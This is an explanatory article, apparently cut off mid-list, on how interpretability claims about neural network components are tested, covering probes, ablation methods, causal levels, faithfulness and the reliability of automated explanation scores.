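# How interpretability claims about neural network components are validated

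## What an interpretation claims and what a test can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers divide a network into parts and describe what each part does. For example, they might say that one neuron responds to French text, or that a group of parts determines which name should come next in a sentence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts its data well. Engineers don't design the parts for these roles, so researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split this work into three steps: decompose the network, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. They complain that researchers have often treated proposals as conclusions.

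An interpretation is a proposal about what an internal part of a neural network does, and that part is called a component. Interpretations are hard to test because a claim like "this neuron detects French" can mean several different things, and a test that supports one meaning may have no bearing on the others.

### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to.

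Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. For example, a head can bring information about whether a subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

The other main component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write its effect on the residual stream h in a form equivalent to this:

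h_new = h + W_out · σ(W_in · γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

Here γ rescales the vector, the W and b terms are learned matrices and offsets, and σ is a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. Each entry of σ(…) is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron multiplies the matching column of W_out by its activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

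Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply a neuron's output column by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores the neuron directly raises. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation and found that they raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lower-case ones. The calculation misses a neuron's effects through later layers.

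Individual neurons are often poor components to interpret, although they are the obvious choice. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that picked out a single compound word almost perfectly in the test data, but were active for many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. This works when only a few properties occur at once. Researchers search for these directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, though two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features. A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of components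 and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour.

### Four claims about one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for single neurons whose activations distinguish the languages of European Parliament proceedings. They found one that was active on French and little else. Someone who calls it "the French neuron" could be making any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

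| Claim | Applied to the French neuron | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the component carries the information | Its activation distinguishes French from other text | On new text from other sources, the activation no longer separates French from the rest |
| Effect: the component influences the output | Changing its activation changes the model's predictions | No change to its activation alters any prediction, even with similar neurons out of action |
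| Role: the component does a stated job | It signals to later layers that the text is French, and they adjust their predictions | Its removal harms Spanish as much as French, or harms only French verbs |
| Mechanism: this set of parts is how the network does the task | The neuron and certain named others are how the model keeps to French | The intact model relies on parts outside the set, or the parts interact differently from the account given |

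Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and borrow a warning from neuroscience about inferring a component's role from the effect of disabling it. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, so its effect was a poor measure of what the silenced region itself contributes.

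Even establishing presence takes some care. Averaging the neuron's activation over whole passages cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded its activation on each token. They found that it is active on French names in text that is not French. Whether this counts against the interpretation depends on what "French" is taken to include. They also acknowledge that ruling out other, rare triggers would mean searching billions of tokens.

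To test the effect of a neuron associated with French, researchers fixed it at zero and measured the model's prediction error. In the 70-million-parameter model, the error on French passages rose by 8% on average, while the error on other languages hardly changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with the smaller model's 12,000, zeroing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

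A claim about a neuron's role must predict something that claims about other roles would not. If a neuron works by passing information to later layers, most of its effect on the output should go through them. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a way to check this for neurons that respond to German. The researchers run the model normally and store the activations of all later layers. They then run it again with the neuron fixed at its average value for English text and the later layers fixed at their stored activations. Any change in the output is the neuron's direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the neuron alone and give the later layers the activations they would have had if the neuron were fixed at its English average.

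Language features also show how a stated role can be too narrow or too broad. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing French SAE features raised the error on French more than on Spanish and left the error on Japanese almost unchanged, which fits a French role. But in six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "French" is too narrow a label there. Elsewhere the label is too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that the French features in earlier layers concern things like verb endings, while those in deeper layers concern phrase boundaries and discourse markers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise lists one neuron for French connectors and another for French words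 of possession.

### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence that information is present in a model's activations comes from probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. This is because researchers first train the model on its own task and freeze it, then train the probe without reference to the model's output.

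A high probe score may not reflect the model's training. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights. The review also covers work by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Some probes did well on those labels too. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

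To test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, one has to remove that information and see how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early Google language model. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction or directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common answer. The first probe for the starts of phrases was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for guessing the most common answer. Deleting this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%, which was high because the word itself was visible in the input. For fine-grained parts of speech, the first probe was 90% accurate, and deleting the information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

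Removing part-of-speech information meant deleting 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 585 random ones already brought accuracy down to 56%. The experiment can therefore attribute only the further drop, from 56% to 12%, to parts of speech. The phrase result is also limited because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and still carry them at the end without using them there.

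Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, a more recent Google model, both by their weight in a true/false probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, against 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Part of this difference arises because the shared features were selected for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the figures were 12% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. A large weight in the probe is still a poor guide to a feature's importance in the model, but removing the probe-only features does change some answers.

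An ablation that has no effect on accuracy also does not prove that the model ignores a variable. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could recover the nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), and deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. But when the researchers intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found signs that depth helps determine where attention goes.

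*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects: replacing some middle-layer activations flips the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from them.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such evidence using three levels of causal question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher level. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the same levels apply to the French neuron. Let h be the neuron's activation and y the model's next word.

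*Observation* tests whether h and y are associated, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). Probes fall into this category, as do verbal descriptions whose only support is that they predict when a component is active. Suppose the neuron is active whenever the model is about to write a French word. An earlier component might recognise French and drive both the neuron and the prediction, while the neuron itself has no effect on the output.

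In an *intervention*, a researcher sets h to a chosen value and measures the resulting distribution of y, written p(y | do(h := h̃)). Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions that overwrite or alter activations. A change in y shows that the neuron is not idle. But the result is only an average over the prompts tested, for the replacement value used, and it is compatible with many accounts of what the neuron does.

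*Counterfactual* questions concern a single case. For example, if the model continued a sentence with "chat", would it have written something else had the neuron been inactive? Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. As Joshi and colleagues note, it is harder to specify what stays fixed, such as whether later layers may respond to the change, and what value counts as inactive. Applying the answer for one sentence to others also requires a model of how the parts depend on one another.

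In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as claiming more than the method could support. They rated the strength of claims partly by verb ("encodes", "mediates"), and researchers often use these verbs loosely, so the count measures wording more than error. Results are also easy to misreport. Joshi and colleagues write in their own appendix that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had minimal effect, but Elazar and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 12%.

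### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring or keeping only that component produces the behaviour. Testing the two properties takes different experiments, and Sharma and colleagues ran both on their bracket models. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Blocking attention to that position cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random position cut it by about one, so the connection was necessary. The researchers then pasted activations from a clean run into a run on corrupted input. This repaired nothing when done before the second layer's attention step but repaired the behaviour completely when done immediately after it, so the state at that point was sufficient.

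Results in larger models are seldom this clear, because several components may do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of neurons responsible for the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, so each would look unnecessary if tested alone, but removing several together can disrupt the prediction substantially. Later components may also compensate for a missing one, which Hu and colleagues discuss as self-repair. The 0.2% rise in the larger Pythia model could therefore mean that the neuron matters little there or that other neurons compensate for it, and zeroing it alone cannot show which.

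Redundancy also means that a set of components sufficient for a behaviour may not be a full account of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a compact set can explain all of a behaviour and still omit components that contribute to it. Circuit researchers separately require completeness, meaning that the circuit includes every component the model uses for the task.

### Faithfulness and identifiability

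Researchers in this field call a correct explanation "faithful". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work relies on, between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argued that human ratings can measure only plausibility, since anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation when the model is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though its explanations of the model's reasoning would all be false.

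Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from what the model does on some inputs, and a single counterexample is too easy to find to be very informative. It is more useful to ask how far an explanation holds and for which inputs. There is still no agreed measure of this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers as still assessing faithfulness through proxies, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

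In circuit research, "faithfulness" names one such proxy, a score for how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Inferring faithfulness in the original sense from a high score requires assuming that matching outputs imply a matching process. Jacovi and Goldberg listed that assumption among those behind existing tests, without endorsing it. The assumption can fail, since two programs can sort the same list by different methods and return identical results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that agreement between circuit and model on a single input gives very limited information about whether their algorithms are alike.

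A higher score also does not reliably identify the circuit that behaves more like the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four automated search methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's while everything outside the circuit carried activations from another prompt. On separate prompts, they then counted how often the circuit and the model gave the same answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answer less often than the other circuit did. Some disagreement is expected because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers, and neither tests the mechanism directly.

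A sound test may also fail to single out one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. If several do, they form an equivalence class, and the evidence can establish only what they all have in common. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be identifiable to count as faithful.

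An autoencoder's reconstruction error does not determine its internal coordinates. Suppose r encodes an activation vector x and q decodes it, with training that minimises the error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². For any invertible function a, the encoder a⁻¹∘r and the decoder q∘a have exactly the same error, since a and a⁻¹ cancel. But the new coordinates can thoroughly mix the original ones, so a coordinate that represented French in one solution can represent a blend of French and legal language in another. SAEs add a penalty on the number and size of active features, which excludes many of these mixtures but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, does not guarantee a unique solution.

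## Predicting a component's activations from its explanation

Gurnee and colleagues could check their French neuron against text whose language they already knew. Most components have no such test set, because nobody knows in advance what they respond to. Researchers therefore test an explanation by checking whether someone who knows only the explanation can predict where in an unfamiliar text the component is active. A network has too many components for people to do this by hand, so language models write the explanations and make the predictions. This is called automated interpretability, and researchers often use its scores to argue that one SAE has more interpretable features than another.

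### The procedure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the details of each step:

1. Run the model on a large body of text (here 50,000 passages) and record the neuron's activation on every token.
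2. Show a language model, the explainer, the 20 passages with the strongest activations. It writes a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".
3. Give the description to a second language model, the simulator, which doesn't see the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the test, Bills and colleagues mixed passages that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, because random passages alone would rarely activate it.

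OpenAI's announcement of the work reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly, and neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in that layer and adjusted each one to raise its score, which brought their average to 0.718. A low score can therefore mean that the component has no simple description, rather than that the explainer did badly.

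Later work moved from neurons to SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to explain each feature from 40 short passages, at a cost of about $200 per million features. They could only explain features that were active in their sample of text. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens.

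### Four ways to score a prediction

*Simulation* is the score that Bills and colleagues used. It is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose the explanation is "French words" and the test text has four tokens, "She whispered bonjour madame". The neuron's activations are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 6 and 4. Both lists average 3, so the deviations are −3, −3, 1, 5 and −3, −1, 3, 1. Their products sum to 9 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 20, and the squared deviations sum to 44 and 20. The correlation is 20/√880, or about 0.67. The simulator predicted the highest activations for the two French words but ranked those two in the wrong order. Multiplying all its predictions by ten would not change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the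 values and not on their size.

Simulation is expensive because it predicts a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and a passage, and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. With Llama 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimate that either test costs about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

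Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers nearly all the text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers a lot of text that doesn't. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". According to Paulo and colleagues, an explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can still do well at fuzzing, though it will tend to do worse at detection.

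The *purity* metric from *FADE* (2025) starts from the concept instead. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers discard the doubtful cases, rated 1. They rank the remaining passages by how strongly each activates the feature and calculate the average precision. For example, if only the first and third passages in the ranking express the concept, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so purity is the average of the two, 0.83. Low purity means unrelated text also activates the feature strongly.

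### One neuron, several meanings

An explainer can only describe the text it is given, which can make its explanation misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, they were about what a song means. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were reports of events that began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Any one of these datasets would have supported a confident explanation that did not fit the others.

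Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and in random sets of sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in activation space had patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases.

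Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a subject, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. The results also depended on the annotator, with one finding patterns in 90% of the directions they looked at and another in 56%.

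Some directions kept a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as activation rose in all four datasets. Chance would produce such a trend in a single dataset 1.7% of the time, and in all four far less often. But researchers can't identify these directions from the top sentences of one dataset. The study used one vector per sentence from a single model, so its results don't establish how often explanations of individual tokens in current models fail in the same way.

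A milder version of the problem arises within one dataset. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific, but did worse on passages that activated the feature weakly. Explanations based on the whole range of activations covered more of these passages but could become too vague to be useful.

### High scores for wrong explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's best explanations more strictly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

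To test whether a neuron activates on the strings its explanation covers, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. To test whether the explanation covers the strings that activate the neuron, they searched a large body of text for such strings and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings that the explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron that was supposed to respond to days of the week was inactive on a sentence about Thursday.

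The explanations did contain information, since pairing them with random neurons gave a score of zero. The standard was also harsh, because any activation above zero counted, even though GPT-4 had written the explanations from examples with the strongest activations.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten passages: five that strongly activate the neuron, which will all contain "2000", and five random ones. The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share p of all passages contains it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. With "2001" in one passage per thousand, the test would miss the mistake more than 99% of the time.

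One remedy is to write test passages based on the explanation. *FADE* includes a clarity score, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes as measuring whether text generated to fit the explanation activates the feature more than random text does. The test would then include sentences about 2001.

Human raters can miss the same kind of error. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures only recall. They recommend calculating the correlation over the whole dataset. Labelling every image for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600 for the image models they studied, so they estimate the correlation from a carefully chosen sample.

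The mix of test passages matters because most features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature, but their tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. If one in 10,000 ordinary passages activates the feature, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds would wrongly accept about 1,000 of the others. A good score on a balanced test therefore doesn't mean that text matching the explanation will usually activate the feature. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because a random test set may contain no text that activates a rare feature, in which case it can't test the explanation, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

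Harder negative examples can expose explanations that are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. If a feature responds only to French legal text, the label "French" is more likely to fail on such passages than on random English ones. The test also uses separate articles for writing explanations and for testing them, and has two language models test each other's explanations.

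Vague wording makes any of these tests harder to interpret. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues also cite the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

### Whether the scores repeat

If a score measures something about a feature, it should stay much the same when the test is repeated. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this for SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. For each draw, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that most strongly activated the feature, and generated a new explanation and new scores.

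They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes between conditions. An ICC near 1 means features keep their scores across conditions, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

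| Score | New body of text | New draw of examples | Different explainer | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

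A feature's simulation score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next. Rewording the explanation hardly changes simulation or detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on the explanation's meaning. Rewording does change fuzzing scores considerably.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures. The choices made in testing together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the architecture did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture accounted for the most variation, 11%, in detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50%.

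These scores are least reliable for picking out individual features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Averages over hundreds of features were much steadier because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. A large difference between two SAEs' averages could therefore be real, but a small difference on a single draw is weak evidence that the SAEs differ.

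The study's ICC can be low because the test is noisy or because all the features are about equally easy to explain. A feature may also score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it is specialised, although the scores disagreed even between two collections of general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues print a simulation prompt that calls for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues predicted every token, so the original form of simulation may be more or less stable than these figures suggest. The study measures only reliability, so it does not show whether the test measures the right thing.

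### Scoring without reading the explanation

A high score can come from the way the test is built instead of from the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of SAE features. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive examples accepted and the share of negative examples rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

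In a positive example, Neuronpedia's software marks the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a negative example, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active at all in the positive examples. More tokens are active at all than reach the 30% threshold, so negative examples have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for positive examples. In one test, every positive example had one mark and every negative example had two, so counting the marks would be enough to get all 25 answers right.

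Chen tried this on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The rule doesn't use the explanation. Given the number of marks used for negatives, it accepts every example with a different number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and the stored activations. A version of the rule that isn't given the number used for negatives scored 0.905 on the same features and 0.902 on another 500, where the language models scored 0.844.

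The language models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the examples so that positives and negatives had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. The original score alone couldn't rule out counting, since a judge could have scored higher by ignoring the explanation.

Simulation tests have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia cuts most of its example passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token, and predicting activity on that token alone gives an average correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's data for 400 neurons, predicting a passage's true average activation for every token in it scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No real simulator would know those averages, but the comparison shows how much of the score can come from distinguishing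 active passages from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

Chen then built a fairer test for 49 features, using passages cut at random positions from ordinary web text. When Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, was given the real explanations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations. When the explanations were shuffled between features, the correlation was 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The explanations therefore help to predict activations, though modestly. For a single feature, a correlation of 0.33 would account for about 11% of the variance.

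Chen cautions that these results do not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A shortcut that raises every score by a similar amount does not change the order, and Jev ranked the features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the fairer ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). A test that Chen had specified in advance found no evidence that the shortcut changed the order. This is weak reassurance, because in all 200 attempts the test also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted in half the features. Chen recommends that researchers publish, alongside every score, the best score achievable without the explanation. This would not address the separate problem that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score close to those trained on real ones.

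### When a component is active and what it does

A good score on a well-built test supports a claim about when a component is active on text like the test text, but not about its effect on the output. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start, with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Both accounts predict the same activations, so even a perfect simulation score couldn't show which is correct.

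Bills and colleagues did propose a score that involves the output. The idea is to replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and see how far the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D is the average distance between the altered model's output probabilities and the intact model's. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than fixing the neuron at its average. Because this score takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the predictions preserve the neuron's effect, whatever that effect is, so it would not settle the case of the full stops.

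Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether neurons chosen by their explanations affect the model's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones respond to the relevant words changed it much more often. No single neuron was enough to change the answer in any task. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons to edit. They could still be right that a neuron is active on years, since the model may spread that information over hundreds of neurons.

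A feature's effect on the output can also be easy to describe when its activations are hard to predict. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Among the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to explain. *From Input to Output* (2026) accordingly scores explanations of a feature's input and output separately. An input explanation must score at least 0.8 both for covering the text that activates the feature and for excluding text that doesn't, and the explanation of the feature's effect on the output must pass a separate test.

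## Ablation: removing a component to see what breaks

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component by removing it and measuring how the output changes. Later layers take the component's activation as input, so the researcher has to replace that activation with some other value, and the result depends a good deal on which value they choose.

### Three replacement values

Let a(x) be the component's normal activation on input x, and let M(x; v) be the model's output when a researcher sets that activation to v. The damage is the drop in performance from M(x; a(x)) to M(x; v), averaged over inputs. The three common methods differ only in their choice of v.

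| Method | Replacement value v | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the model need this component to produce anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | ā, the average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | Does the model need the activation to vary from input to input? |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for another input x′, drawn at random | Does the model need the value that belongs to this input? |

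Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its margin is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the wrong one. The rest of the network contributes 6 to the margin, and one neuron adds its activation, which is always near 2.5, for a total of about 8.5. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which cuts the margin to 6. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, 2.5, so the margin barely changes. The neuron raises the margin by a nearly constant amount, but it carries no information about the question.

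A second neuron could have an activation of +2.5 when the correct answer is A and −2.5 when it is B, and push the output towards A by that amount. It would also add 2.5 to the correct option's margin every time. If A and B were equally common, its average activation would be zero.

| Margin after | Constant neuron | Informative neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Zero ablation | 6 | 6 |
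| Mean ablation | about 8.5 | 6 |
| Resample ablation | about 8.5 | 8.5 or 3.5, depending on the other question's answer |

Zero ablation can't tell the two neurons apart, but the other two methods can.

Large models contain extreme cases of neurons whose activations are nearly constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that up to four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the typical one and hardly vary between inputs. Setting these four to zero in one early layer reduced average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75% and left the model unable to predict ordinary text. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%.

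Mean ablation also depends on the reference set, because averaging preserves whatever all the reference inputs share. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification. Every such sentence repeats one name, and the model uses that repetition to find the answer. Averaging over these sentences would preserve the repetition, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

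### Neurons that passed the usual checks

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, that closely resembles the constant neuron in the example. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz picked 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much zeroing each one reduced the margin, and then measured the effect of zeroing each of their 4,096 subsets.

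By the usual standards, the results were excellent:

- Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers did nothing.
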